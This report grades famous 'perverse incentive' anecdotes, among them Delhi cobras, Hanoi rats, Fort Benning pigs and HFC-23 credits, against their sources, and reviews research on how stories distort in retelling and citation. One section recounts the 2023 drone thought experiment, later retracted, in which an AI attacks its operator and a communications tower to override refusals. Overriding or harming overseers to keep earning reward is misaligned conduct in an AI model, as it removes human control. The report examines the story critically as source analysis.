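None of these documents mentions a bounty in Delhi. Friends of Snakes Society doesn't discuss the city at all and treats the tale as one about British India in general.

Delhi probably had a snake reward. The city was then in Punjab province, and Fayrer's list gives Punjab's rate as two annas a snake, the same as Madras had paid at the start. *Killed By Poisonous Snakes* says that Punjab spent less on rewards for wild animals, including snakes, in 1876 than before, so the province was paying something. A villager near Delhi who brought in a dead cobra in the late 1870s could presumably have claimed two annas, but there is no record of anyone doing so.

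It is doubtful that the city had a plague of cobras. The *Gazetteer of the Delhi District* (1913), an official handbook, gives an average of 15 recorded snakebite deaths a year in a district of about 689,000 people at the 1901 census, or roughly 2 per 100,000. Fayrer's 20,000 deaths among some 200 million people come to about 10 per 100,000. According to the handbook, the countryside was too crowded and too thoroughly farmed for snakes to thrive. It does report that the cobra was the most common venomous snake, and that no one could effectively exterminate the snakes living on the edges of the city and in its ruins. Delhi may have been different forty years earlier, but *Historic UK's The Cobra Effect*, a popular account that calls the tale "anecdotal, yet plausible", gives no source for its claim that the cobra situation there was "so bad".

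Mark Twain, who died in 1910, joked about the idea in his autobiography. He wrote that his wife once paid a servant a bounty for killing flies, and that their children saw a chance to get rich. Any government could have told her, he said, that a bounty is the best way to increase wolves in America, rabbits in Australia and snakes in India, because "every patriot goes to raising them". Twain had evidently heard something about Indian snakes, but he was making fun of bounties in general and didn't mention Delhi or a release of snakes.

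The next known step in the story's history involves books for churches. Leslie Brickman's 2002 book *Preparing the 21st Century Church* cites Christian Schwarz's 1996 church manual, *NCD Implementation Guide*, and later writers have given both as sources for the cobra story. If the citation is right, the story was circulating as a lesson for clergymen before economists made it famous.

The German economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, which is about how to avoid wrong turns in economic policy. According to Friends of Snakes Society, he repeated the anecdote without checking any historical records. A fable would have illustrated his argument about incentives just as well, but because a professor had published the story, other people could cite it.

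It isn't clear who put the story in Delhi. The city became the capital of British India after 1911, so a storyteller might well have picked it as the setting for a story about the British worrying about snakes, but that is a guess. The modern versions also have details that none of the colonial writers supplied. In the newsletter Consequences, families keep breeding pairs in pits, feed the young until they are big enough, and take them to payment stations. Phipson and Nicholson, who lived in India and were interested in exactly this question, described nothing of the kind. A later section covers experiments on how people retell stories, which suggest why such details might be added.

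### What Friends of Snakes Society established

The Friends of Snakes Society published its investigation in 2025 and has since expanded it. The additions seem to include the 1877 resolution and Fayrer's note, both from the National Archives of India. They improve the report, partly because they complicate its case. They show that some officials believed people would breed snakes and that a prominent doctor thought they wouldn't, but neither document reports any observation of what people did.

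The society's documents indicate that the bounties were real and sometimes enormous, and that by 1873 people were alleging that others bred cobras to collect them. Two men with relevant knowledge thought this unlikely. The society also looked for contemporary accounts of breeding operations and for prosecutions, and found none. It goes further than these findings, concluding that the evidence suggests the whole thing "almost certainly never happened".

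The society is a conservation group whose report ends with an appeal against killing snakes, and it reasonably objects to a tale that caricatures Indians as cunning. This doesn't make its quotations unreliable, but it may have affected which ones it chose and how it read them. The missing last sentence of the 1887 note and the generous view of Fayrer both favour the society's conclusion. The society also argues that people told no such rumours about tigers or wolves, and takes this as a sign that the snake rumour came from colonial imagination. A simpler explanation is that snake eggs are much easier to keep at home than tigers or wolves.

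Independent support comes mostly from people who are not historians of colonial India. The economist Bibek Debroy called the tale apocryphal in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) and wrote that he had seen nothing to suggest it ever occurred. He wasn't hostile to such stories, since he accepted the one about a rat bounty in Hanoi. In the magazine article *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024), Le Breton found "little evidence" for the Delhi story. Both wrote before the society published, so they did not get their doubts from it, but doubting a story takes much less work than searching the archives for it. O'Brien's 2012 post for the British Library does rest on an archive, and he had no apparent interest in the debate. The post confirms that Nicholson worried about people gaming the reward but includes no case of breeding.

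### When a missing record counts

How strongly "we found no record" counts against an event depends on r, the chance that the searchers would have found a record if the event had happened. They would find nothing with probability 1 − r if it had happened, and would certainly find nothing if it hadn't, so a fruitless search multiplies the odds that it happened by 1 − r. Someone who starts at 50% should end up at about 5% if r = 0.95, but at 49% if r = 0.05.

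For r to be high, somebody must have had a reason to write the event down, the record must have survived, and the searchers must have looked where it was kept. The value of r differs from a catalogue's recording probability, although the two behave alike, and it can vary a lot between parts of one story.

If a family in Madras had raised a few cobras in its back yard, hardly anyone would have recorded it, so the lack of a record is little evidence either way. No number of failed searches could show that nobody in British India ever bred a snake for money.

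The best argument against breeding on a scale that mattered to a government is that officials suspected it for decades and apparently never confirmed it. District officers kept mentioning the rumours in their reports, and an officer who had found a yard full of breeding cobras would have had good reason to report it. So would his superiors in Bombay, who in 1877 wanted an argument against higher rewards. Ten years later the Bombay government was still asking naturalists whether the rumour was likely to be true. This argument doesn't depend much on how thoroughly anyone has searched the archives since.

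The absence of prosecutions is weaker evidence against the breeding story, because nothing in the published documents suggests that breeding snakes for the reward was an offence. The government might have refused to pay a breeder it caught.

For Delhi itself, r is lower, because Friends of Snakes Society doesn't appear to have searched there. It cites British newspapers, papers and officials elsewhere in India, the Bombay journal, and proceedings of the Bombay and Indian governments, but no Delhi newspaper or Punjab district file.

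The Punjab Government's *Gazetteer of the Delhi District* (1904) is a book of statistics with tables on horse and mule breeding, vaccinations, post offices and much else, but its index lists no table of snakes killed or rewards paid. This is very weak evidence against a cobra bounty, because the index also lists no table of rewards for leopards and wolves, which the district was paying a few years later. The 1913 handbook gives the rewards for leopards and wolves and then goes straight on to a paragraph about snakes and the deaths they cause, with no mention of a reward for killing them. If the district had been paying for dead cobras in about 1910, the payments would very probably appear there. That is decent evidence about 1910, but it can't show what the district paid in the 1870s.

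If the breeders released enough snakes to leave Delhi with more cobras than before, the release should have left the clearest trace of any part of the story. British papers as far away as Yorkshire printed mere insinuations about snake-breeding, so an editor in India would surely have reported a city full of abandoned cobras. Nobody has produced such a report. The whole story can't be more probable than this part of it, so "almost certainly never happened" is a fair verdict on the Delhi story, even though the society hasn't searched Delhi's own records. That verdict would be too strong for the smaller claim that someone in British India once bred a snake to collect two annas.

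## Other famous stories checked against their sources

Writers who tell the Delhi story usually tell others along with it. Eight of these are checked here by asking what the usual version claims and who first put it on record. Each story then gets one of four grades:

1. Documented: records or measurements from the time support the event, the harm and its cause.
2. Documented but embellished: something did go wrong in roughly the way people describe, but the usual version adds or changes a part that matters to the moral.
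3. Unsupported: nobody has produced decent evidence of the harm, although it may have happened.
4. A joke or thought experiment retold as fact: the story goes back to somebody who made it up and did not mean it as a report.

The Delhi cobra bounty is unsupported on this scale, since there is no evidence of the release that supposedly did the harm.

### Hanoi's rat tails

In the usual version, the French authorities in Hanoi feared an outbreak of plague in 1902 and offered one cent for every dead rat. They asked only for the tail because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. People cut the tails off live rats and released them to breed, or raised rats on farms outside the city, and Hanoi ended up with more rats than before.

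The modern versions of the Hanoi rat story go back to one historian, Michael Vann of Sacramento State University. In 1995 he was researching the history of Hanoi in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. To relieve his boredom he ordered files with odd titles, and one was called "Destruction of Animals in the City". It held about a hundred identical forms giving the number of rats killed each day in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902, as he told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a 2020 interview.

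The first forms record a few hundred rats a day. Vann read some of the later figures on the radio programme Freakonomics in 2012: 7,442 on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. (Some retellings give the second figure as 20,112 on 21 June.) The count then fell to thousands, hundreds, dozens and, on the last form, zero. Nothing in the file explained these changes. According to Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), Vann looked for the rest of the story in other archives, memoirs and medical records, first in Aix and then in Marseille, Paris and Hanoi.

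A file from the time documents the killing of the rats. Vann and Clarke reprint material from it in their 2018 book, a history told partly as a comic, and list Hanoi's central police commissioner as the file's author. The totals may be unreliable, since Vann regards many of the colony's statistics as best guesses, but officials did run a very large campaign against rats.

The famous figure of 20,000 may have nothing to do with tails. On Freakonomics, the French hired Vietnamese exterminators to go down into the sewers, where they killed the 20,114 rats. The French offered the public a bounty only afterwards, because the exterminators were not reducing the rat population. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, an article based on a conversation with Vann, gives the same order of events. In the interview with Franceschini, however, the sewer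 workers went on strike, the city offered the bounty, and hundreds of thousands of rats seemed to die as a result.

If the bounty began in April and officials discovered the fraud about three months later, as Vann told both interviewers, the fall to zero in July could mark the end of the scheme. If the bounty began after the June peak, officials discovered the fraud after the last form, and the file probably contains little or nothing about it. The fall could then have some other cause, such as the strike.

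The claims about tailless rats and rat farms need documents of their own, and Vann does not name any in these accounts. He told Gilbert that officials found rats without tails just outside Hanoi, then investigated and found farms in suburban villages. In the Freakonomics version, a single health official came across a farm while checking a village beyond the city limits. Vann also describes a network that smuggled rats in from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam, again without naming a document. Saigoneer does mention police reports, but as Vann's source for how people felt when the French burned houses and took away bodies to stop the plague.

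The book by Vann and Clarke reprints thirteen items on the plague, including a report on deaths in Hanoi in 1903, a doctor's history of plague in Indochina, and the memoirs of a Frenchman living there at the time. One of these may well be the source for the rat farms, but the titles don't indicate this. Anyone who wants to cite the farms as fact should start with the notes to Vann's 2003 article in the journal French Colonial History, and cite the document they lead to.

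Vann holds that the Hanoi case can be shown and the cobra case cannot, and on Freakonomics he said he was "pushing for the rat effect, in lieu of the cobra effect". The evidence for Hanoi is indeed stronger. Vann, who spent years in the relevant archives, reports that officials in Hanoi discovered the fraud, whereas the officials in India who suspected breeding apparently never confirmed it. But the Hanoi account is still one person's reading of the records. Debroy wrote in The Week that the rat story was true, but he relied on Vann, so his article is not independent confirmation.

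The weakest part of the usual version is its ending, in which the bounty leaves Hanoi with more rats. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious because their spending was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi", but nobody had counted the rats before or after. Catching a rat, cutting off its tail and releasing it doesn't change the number of rats, and rats farmed outside the city don't add to those in the sewers unless they escape. Tail-cutting and farming would have made the bounty useless and expensive, which in Hirschman's terms is futility. For the result to be perverse, with more rats than before, farmed or smuggled rats must have escaped in large numbers. That is possible, and would have been dangerous in a city afraid of plague, but it is a guess.

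The Hanoi story is documented but embellished.

### Pigs at Fort Benning

In the usual story about the US Army's bounty on feral pigs, hunters bought tails cheaply from butchers, sold them to the Army for $40 each, and left the pigs to multiply. The earliest evidence comes from the base's bounty program and from Auburn University biologists whom the Army had already hired to study ways of removing pigs. One of them, doctoral student Rob Holtfreter, tracked pigs by GPS and trapped them.

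Holtfreter told Freakonomics that there were perhaps 1,000 pigs on the base when the bounty began in 2007. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than that, yet his data showed the population growing. He checked the hunters' kill records against what he knew of the places they named. Some hunters claimed to have killed 30 pigs in two weeks on a sandy hill where the Army drove tanks, and he did not believe them.

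Other evidence of cheating is mostly second-hand. A meat processor near the base said people occasionally rang to ask for tails. A taxidermist said people had approached a friend who had a pig farm. One of the base's biologists said he had no record of bought tails, and his colleague declined to comment. Most of the people the programme interviewed had heard the rumours, but few thought cheating was widespread.

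However common it was, buying tails can't explain the herd's growth. It explains how hunters could report more than 1,000 kills without shrinking the herd, because some of the tails came from other pigs. For the herd to grow, the wild pigs had to breed faster or die less often, and the base was feeding them. Hunters could fill a 40-gallon bucket with cafeteria leftovers, including steaks and butter, and spread them out as bait. Holtfreter described groups of 15 or 20 pigs coming to eat, and a hunter might shoot three or four of them. The others left well fed and learned to be wary of the sound of tyres on gravel.

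The explanation involving bait and trophy males comes from the Auburn group's later field study. Freakonomics adds that a drought was ending and there was more food in the woods, so some of the growth would have happened without any bounty, though it is hard to say how much. The programme's dates are also uncertain. Most accounts put it in 2007–2008, but Freakonomics says it ended after three years and about $125,000, which would pay for some 3,100 tails.

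This story is documented but embellished. The evidence for it is much better than for the stories about cobras and rats, because Holtfreter estimated the number of animals while the bounty was running. Without those estimates, the Army would have had only the tails to judge by, and they made the bounty look successful.

### Cats over Borneo

The story goes that in the 1950s the World Health Organization sprayed houses in Borneo with the insecticide DDT to kill malaria-carrying mosquitoes. Geckos ate the poisoned insects, cats ate the geckos and died, and rats overran the villages. Roofs also fell in, because the DDT had killed the wasps that kept thatch-eating caterpillars in check. To deal with the rats, the authorities parachuted 14,000 cats into the jungle.

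The public health researcher Patrick O'Shaughnessy investigated this in a 2008 article, *Parachuting Cats and Crushed Eggs*. In 1960 the Royal Air Force did fly cats from Singapore to the highlands of Sarawak, then a British colony in Borneo, and drop them by parachute in crates. But newspapers of the time mention 23 cats, and the figure of 14,000 comes from later accounts.

The story about the roofs comes from a separate source, a short 1963 report in the World Health Organization's Bulletin. That report is about North Borneo, a different colony, so the usual version combines what happened in two places into one chain of events.

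The claim that geckos passed the poison to the cats is doubtful. Cats brush against walls and lick their fur, so a cat in a sprayed house can swallow the insecticide without eating anything poisoned. This matters because people tell the story to teach that poison travels up a food chain in ways nobody could foresee. If the cats licked the DDT off their fur, a planner could have foreseen the poisoning by asking what else in the house would touch the walls.

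Many versions also barely mention malaria, which the spraying did reduce. The dead cats were therefore a side effect, and anyone deciding whether to spray again would have to weigh them against the malaria cases prevented.

The story of the cats is documented but embellished.

### The nail factory

A Soviet nail factory had to meet a target set in tonnes, so it made a few gigantic nails that nobody could use. In a longer version of the story, the planners first set the target as a number of nails, and the factory made a huge number of tiny ones.

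The giant nail story comes from a cartoon in Krokodil, a Soviet satirical magazine. It shows an enormous nail hanging in a workshop and a manager pleased to have fulfilled the plan. Western economists who wrote about Soviet planning, among them Alec Nove, repeated it as a joke. Later tellers left out the magazine, so it sounded like a real event at a factory.

The joke reflected a real problem. Khrushchev complained in public that factories made chandeliers needlessly heavy because their plans were set in tonnes, so the chandeliers can be cited as an example of a weight target producing heavy goods. The cartoon is weak evidence that the problem was familiar, since a satirist needs readers who recognise what he is mocking, but it doesn't show what any factory produced.

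The nail factory is a joke retold as fact.

### Skull fragments in Java

G. H. R. von Koenigswald, a palaeontologist who looked for early human fossils in Java in the 1930s, paid local people for each piece of skull they brought him. He later found out that they were breaking large pieces into smaller ones to earn more.

The source is von Koenigswald himself, who set the price and told the story about twenty years later in his popular book *Meeting Prehistoric Man* (1956). He had some reason to turn it into a good anecdote. But he was also admitting to a mistake that had damaged important fossils, and he was well placed to notice the breakage, because a person who fits fragments together can usually tell a fresh break from an old one.

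Some versions add that he stopped paying and that the collectors burned their remaining skulls in revenge. This is hard to believe, because the villagers would have needed a stock of early human skulls, which were so rare that a single one made a palaeontologist's reputation.

The story is documented but embellished. In this report's terms, it shows a side effect, because von Koenigswald got the pieces he paid for, but his payments did not take into account whether they were whole.

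### Tanks and a drone

Two of the best-known cautionary tales about AI have the same weakness as the nail factory or the cobras.

The older story is about a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The US Army supposedly trained one to detect tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on test photographs but failed in use. Somebody realised that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

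Gwern Branwen, a writer who publishes his research on his own website, described his search for the story's source in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. He collected many versions, the earliest from 1992, and they contradict each other on details such as whether the network had learned the weather or the time of day. He could trace none of them to a report by anyone who had built the network. He also found two related anecdotes about research in the 1960s. He thinks the story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether something of this sort could explain another researcher's results.

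The missing report alone is weak evidence, because a military laboratory might never publish a failure. The contradictions are better evidence, because people retelling a real experiment have a paper or a colleague to correct them. If Branwen is right about Fredkin, the story belongs with the thought experiments. Since he calls this origin only probable, "unsupported" is the safer grade.

Like the nail factory story, the tank story illustrates a real problem. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and showed that a network could learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. This helped it predict pneumonia, which was much more common among the X-rays from one hospital than from another. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not seen in training. Branwen recommends using real examples like this instead of the tank story.

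The second story was discredited within days. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, while a human operator had the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes refused permission, which cost the drone points, so it attacked the operator. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send the refusals.

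Newspapers around the world reported this as a simulation that the Air Force had run. The Air Force denied it, and the society added a correction to its summary. In the correction, Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Hamilton's story is a thought experiment retold as fact, and it is the best-sourced story in that grade because Hamilton himself corrected it. He may be right that the outcome is plausible. That depends on an argument about how a system trained on points treats obstacles to earning them, and readers can assess the argument without believing that the test took place. A catalogue that lists the test as an incident presents the argument as though it were an observation.

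### What good documentation looks like

Freakonomics also told the story of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a byproduct when factories make a common coolant, HCFC-22. A United Nations scheme gave companies carbon credits for destroying greenhouse gases, and destroying HFC-23 earned some of the most. Companies responded by making more and more of the coolant so that they would have more HFC-23 to destroy.

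The scheme was the Clean Development Mechanism, which let companies in rich countries meet climate targets partly by buying credits from projects in poorer ones. Some lists attribute it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and does not run such schemes. The mechanism counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and destroying the gas is cheap. The legal scholar Michael Wara wrote in Nature in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the coolant.

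The scheme's administrators foresaw the danger. They admitted only plants that had been operating for some years, and they capped both the amount of coolant and the share of waste gas for which a plant could claim credits. To enforce these limits, they required each plant to report how much coolant it made and how much HFC-23 it generated and destroyed, and outside auditors checked the reports.

The researcher Lambert Schneider used these reports to test the case in a 2011 article, *Perverse Incentives under the CDM*. At some plants, the amount of waste gas per tonne of coolant was lower when the plant could not claim credits and rose when it could. Comparing a plant with itself is a good test because its equipment and managers stay much the same whether or not it can claim credits.

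Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found a clearer case in 2015 at Russian plants under a related scheme, where the authorities had dropped the safeguards. Every project that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another potent greenhouse gas, increased its waste gas to record levels once it could earn credits for the increase.

The usual version oversimplifies how the scheme did harm. The plants did destroy the HFC-23, and the harm came through the credits. Each credit allowed its buyer to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, and if the plant had made the gas only to destroy it, nothing offset that tonne. The European Union stopped accepting credits from HFC-23 projects in 2013.

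Even so, the story is documented. The records cover many plants before and after the payment, and anyone who doubts Schneider's conclusion can look for a plant that behaved differently. None of the other stories is documented nearly as well, although Fort Benning has at least a count of pigs.

### What a mixed catalogue is worth

| Story | Earliest known source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for HFC-23 | Audited reports from the plants | Documented |
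| Hanoi rat tails | Daily forms from 1902 for the killing; Vann's research for the farms | Documented but embellished |
| Fort Benning pigs | Monitoring by Auburn University | Documented but embellished |
| Borneo cats | News reports of the 1960 flight | Documented but embellished |
| Java skull fragments | Von Koenigswald's 1956 book | Documented but embellished |
| Delhi cobras | Rumours about Madras, 1873 | Unsupported |
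| Neural network and tanks | Versions from 1992 | Unsupported |
| Soviet nail factory | Cartoon in Krokodil | Joke retold as fact |
| Drone and operator | Hamilton's talk, 2023 | Thought experiment retold as fact |

Five of the nine stories are based on something that did go wrong, so a catalogue containing all nine would still show that such things happen. That proportion can't be used to estimate how many entries in other catalogues are sound, because these nine are famous, and people tend to investigate a famous story when they already doubt it.

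Lessons about mechanisms lose more of their support. Five of the stories seem to illustrate the claim that people produce more of whatever earns the reward: the cobras, the rats, the pigs' tails, the skulls and HFC-23. But there is no evidence for the cobra breeders, and the trade in pigs' tails, if there was much of one, did not increase the number of pigs. The three remaining cases are of very unequal strength. They are HFC-23, the skulls, which rest on von Koenigswald's testimony, and the Hanoi rat farms, which rest on Vann's authority.

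The errors also do not cancel out, because the changes in all four embellished stories make the moral stronger. In the retellings, two dozen cats became 14,000, a useless rat bounty became one that bred rats, collectors who broke skulls also burned them, and a fraud replaced cafeteria leftovers at Fort Benning. People are still exaggerating the unsupported cobra story in this way. On Freakonomics, a finance professor said that the release had worsened Delhi's cobra problem "by a few orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold.

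That broadcast was itself a small catalogue. It presented the cobra story as fact, then covered the rats, the pigs and HFC-23. The presenter, Stephen Dubner, conceded that "the evidence from the Georgia pig bounty is a bit murky" but then said that "the pattern here is pretty clear". If listeners take the pattern from all four stories together, HFC-23 makes the murky ones seem more credible than their own evidence justifies.

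A compiler can avoid this by printing the source and the grade beside each entry. The compiler should then leave unsupported stories, jokes and thought experiments out of any count, and give embellished stories in their corrected form, which often teaches something different. The corrected Fort Benning story, for example, is a warning about bait rather than butchers, which is more useful to someone planning a pig hunt. Readers interested in AI lose more, since neither of the two AI stories happened as told. Documented AI failures exist, but they come from incident databases, which have their own selection problems.

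## Why some cases are retold and others are never recorded

Retellers of the stories from Hanoi, Fort Benning, Borneo and Java changed details in ways that made the moral stronger. Bad memory alone would presumably have weakened the moral now and then, so it doesn't seem to be the only cause. In *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, Eriksson and Coultas split the passing on of a story into three phases: people choose whether to hear it, remember or forget it, and choose whether to tell someone else. A story can change or disappear in any of these phases. But somebody has to notice a harm before it can become a story, and experiments on retelling can't test that because the experimenter supplies the story.

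### What people choose to pass on

In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) tested whether people spread urban legends partly for the emotion they arouse. They picked disgust because it isn't obvious that anyone would want to share it. In their first experiment, 63 students at Duke University each rated 16 legends from a pool of 112, most of them disgusting ones from websites and collections by the folklorist Jan Brunvand.

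Students were more willing to pass on a legend if they found it interesting, surprising, plausible or disgusting. Disgust had a little over half the effect of interest, and its effect appeared only when the researchers controlled for other features such as plausibility. Whether a legend had a moral or contained practical information made no detectable difference. This casts some doubt on the idea that the cobra story survives because it teaches economics, although some of the legends, such as those about licking toads, may not have had much of a moral.

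Disgusting legends might also differ from other legends in some way the researchers had not measured, so in the second experiment they rewrote 12 of them to be mildly, moderately or very disgusting. One legend is about a man whose soda has a dead rat in it. In the mild version he smells the rat and drinks nothing, while in the worst version he swallows pieces of it. Another 42 students read the rewritten legends. On a seven-point scale, they were 0.71 points more willing to pass on the worst versions than the mild ones, and they were more willing to pass on the worst version for 10 of the 12 legends. They also rated the worst versions as the least plausible.

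The third test is the most relevant to how catalogues form, because Heath and colleagues counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of 76 disgusting legends. They scored each legend for seven kinds of disgusting content, such as contact with vermin. For each further kind a legend contained, the chance that one more site would list it went up by about 20%, while plausibility had no significant effect. But site owners may have copied from one another, and the result can't show whether disgusting legends are listed more often than others, because all 76 were disgusting to some degree.

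Disgust may add a little to the appeal of stories about cobras and rats, but more of the appeal probably comes from seeing clever villagers outwit foolish officials. In the second experiment, students were slightly more willing to pass on stories that made them feel joy or contempt, which fits this guess but doesn't test it.

Fear can keep a story going too. Newsweek warned in 1975 that several American children had died, and hundreds had narrowly escaped injury, from things like razor blades that adults had hidden in Halloween treats. Ten years later, 60% of parents in a poll worried that their children could become victims. Heath and colleagues cite the sociologist Joel Best, who studied every reported incident since 1958 and found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes.

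### What survives the retelling

The Duke students only said what they would pass on, but participants in *The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) actually retold a story. They formed 92 chains of four people, and each person reproduced the story for the next. The story contained clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the ambiguous events became increasingly negative as the story moved along the chain. Raising people's anxiety made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

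The records behind the famous stories are full of ambiguous events, which may have become clearer in the retelling. Madras halved its snake reward in 1873, probably to save money, but someone who half remembers this could easily turn it into officials discovering a fraud. In Hanoi, the daily count of dead rats fell to zero in July 1902, and the forms don't give a reason. Nobody can show that the stories changed in this way, but it would explain why each has a villain or a fool at the point where the documents have a gap.

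Retellers also add details, as they did with the breeding pits in the modern cobra story. Heath and colleagues suggest that people who remember how a story made them feel may fill in what they have forgotten with details that bring the feeling back. They point to a rumour that spread among white residents during the Detroit riots of 1943. At first people said that a white woman had been raped on a bridge, then that she had also been killed, and later that her attacker had thrown her baby into the river.

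Publishing the correct version of a story may not help much. Jagiello and Hills gave people balanced information about nuclear energy or food additives and had them pass it along chains of people. According to their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Bad News Becomes Hysteria in Crowds*, the messages became more negative at each step, especially on the more dreaded topic. Showing people the original text again, which the researchers did in some chains, didn't reduce the negative bias. Participants who knew more about the subject were less prone to it. So a compiler who prints a source and a grade beside each story will help readers who check them, but may do little to correct the version their friends hear.

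These experiments show the direction of a bias but not its size in a real catalogue. A four-person chain is brief, and its members can't check sources. Someone writing a book on failed policies can check sources and has a reputation to protect, but is also retelling stories that have already passed through many more than four people.

People do not always favour bad news when they retell stories. In an earlier experiment described by Heath and colleagues, Heath found that people passed on exaggeratedly bad news about unhappy subjects and exaggeratedly good news about happy ones. If that holds generally, catalogues of backfires exaggerate the harm, and collections of inspiring innovations exaggerate the benefits.

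### Which disasters reach the news

Compilers often hear of a case because journalists reported it, and that reporting can be selective. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) took 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from an international database covering 1968 to 2002, and searched an archive of four American networks' evening news for stories that mentioned both the country and the type of disaster. The networks had covered roughly one disaster in ten.

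Evening news programmes covered about 30% of the 661 earthquakes and volcanic disasters in the database, but fewer than 5% of the 1,101 epidemics, droughts and food shortages. A list compiled from the evening news would therefore have included about 200 sudden disasters and at most 55 slow ones, a ratio of more than three to one, although the database held many more slow disasters than sudden ones.

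Smaller death tolls don't explain why droughts are neglected, since the average drought killed far more people than the average earthquake. Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that, for the same chance of coverage, a food shortage has to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano. (Their introduction gives the figure as 40,000, for a drought.) This ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points, so it takes an enormous number of deaths to close the gap between the two types. To match an eruption that killed 100 people, a food shortage would have to kill 3.9 million, three times as many as the deadliest disaster in the data.

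Their method may also miss some coverage of slow disasters. They counted a story only if a network broadcast it between two days before the disaster and 40 days after. That works well for earthquakes, but a drought has no obvious first day, and they would have missed coverage that began in the fourth month.

The evidence about timing doesn't have this weakness. Disasters that struck during the Olympic Games were about five percentage points less likely to get on the news, and the Games have nothing to do with how severe a foreign disaster is. The result also held when the analysis included only disasters that start on a clear date. In May 1999, for example, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the day that a pupil shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television didn't cover the storm, but a year earlier, when there was less other news, it had covered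 an Indian storm that killed 250 people.

The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, so its victims received American relief, but he made no such declaration for the 1999 storm. News coverage seems to have influenced such decisions quite often. These decisions also affect the records, because relief workers collect data. Eisensee and Strömberg warn that whether figures exist for a disaster may depend on whether it received relief. The database has no usable death toll for 1,498 of the 5,212 disasters. So even a database that supplies the denominator may have better records of the disasters that attracted attention.

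A policy can do harm as slowly as a drought, with no single day on which the harm becomes news. The comparison is limited, because natural disasters aren't policies and compilers have sources other than television.

### Citing the last person who said it

Siebert's book gave later writers a professor to cite for the cobra story. Much the same thing happens in scientific journals, where readers expect somebody to have checked. In *Academic urban legends*, Rekdal (2014) looked into a claim about why people have long believed that spinach is unusually rich in iron. K. Sune Larsson wrote in a medical journal in 1995 that this belief was a myth, caused by a misplaced decimal point that made the iron content look ten times too high. Larsson cited a 1981 article by Hamblin, but Rekdal found that Hamblin gives no source for the decimal error and no names or dates that would help anyone verify it.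 Numerous authors had still repeated the story in articles and books.

The story that a misplaced decimal point had exaggerated the iron in spinach was therefore itself a legend. Mike Sutton, who had investigated it earlier, thought the high figures had another cause, such as contamination or a confusion of fresh with dried spinach. A later blog post, *The wrong old narrative*, reports that the journal *Science* did print a decimal error in 1939, in an article about the iron in dried peas and beans. The blogger suggests that the researcher Arnold Bender mixed this up with other oddities in the record and so started the story about spinach's decimal point in the 1970s.

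People who pride themselves on debunking can spread a story as carelessly as those who believe it. Anyone who now repeats that the Delhi bounty never happened runs the same risk.

Quotations can arise in a similar way. William Stewart, an American public health official, supposedly declared that medicine had finished with infectious diseases. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces this to people who mentioned, secondhand in talks, remarks he had made more than two decades earlier. Someone then printed the quotation with an incorrect citation. Many eminent doctors did hold this view, so a writer who wants to illustrate medical overconfidence can quote one of them instead.

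Unsupported claims can spread widely. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that had not been peer reviewed and gave no evidence for it. The figure appeared in 76 academic articles, which had been cited 4,125 times in total, and in 37 items in the popular media. Some authors had changed the number or its context.

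*MyCites* describes a study in which Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them the cited article did not support the claim at all, and another 11.1% were open to a different reading, sometimes the opposite one. If each citation in a chain independently had a 7.2% chance of being unsupported, a chain of five would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one unsupported citation (1 − 0.928⁵ ≈ 0.31). Ecologists may cite more or less carefully than people who write about policy, and a claim can be true even if someone cited the wrong article for it, but a long chain of citations is still a reason to check the original source.

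Selective citation can also distort the evidence, even when every reference is accurate. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped the citations behind a belief about the cause of a muscle disease, and found that authors mostly cited the laboratory work that supported it and neglected the work that didn't. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that a similar preference protects established myths, because later citations in favour of a claim counteract its critics. The number of books that contain a story is therefore poor evidence for it, since fifty books that depend on Siebert provide about as much evidence as Siebert alone.

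### Harms that look obvious afterwards

Readers of a catalogue of unintended consequences know how each case ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgment. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred judged it more likely than those who were told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the result.

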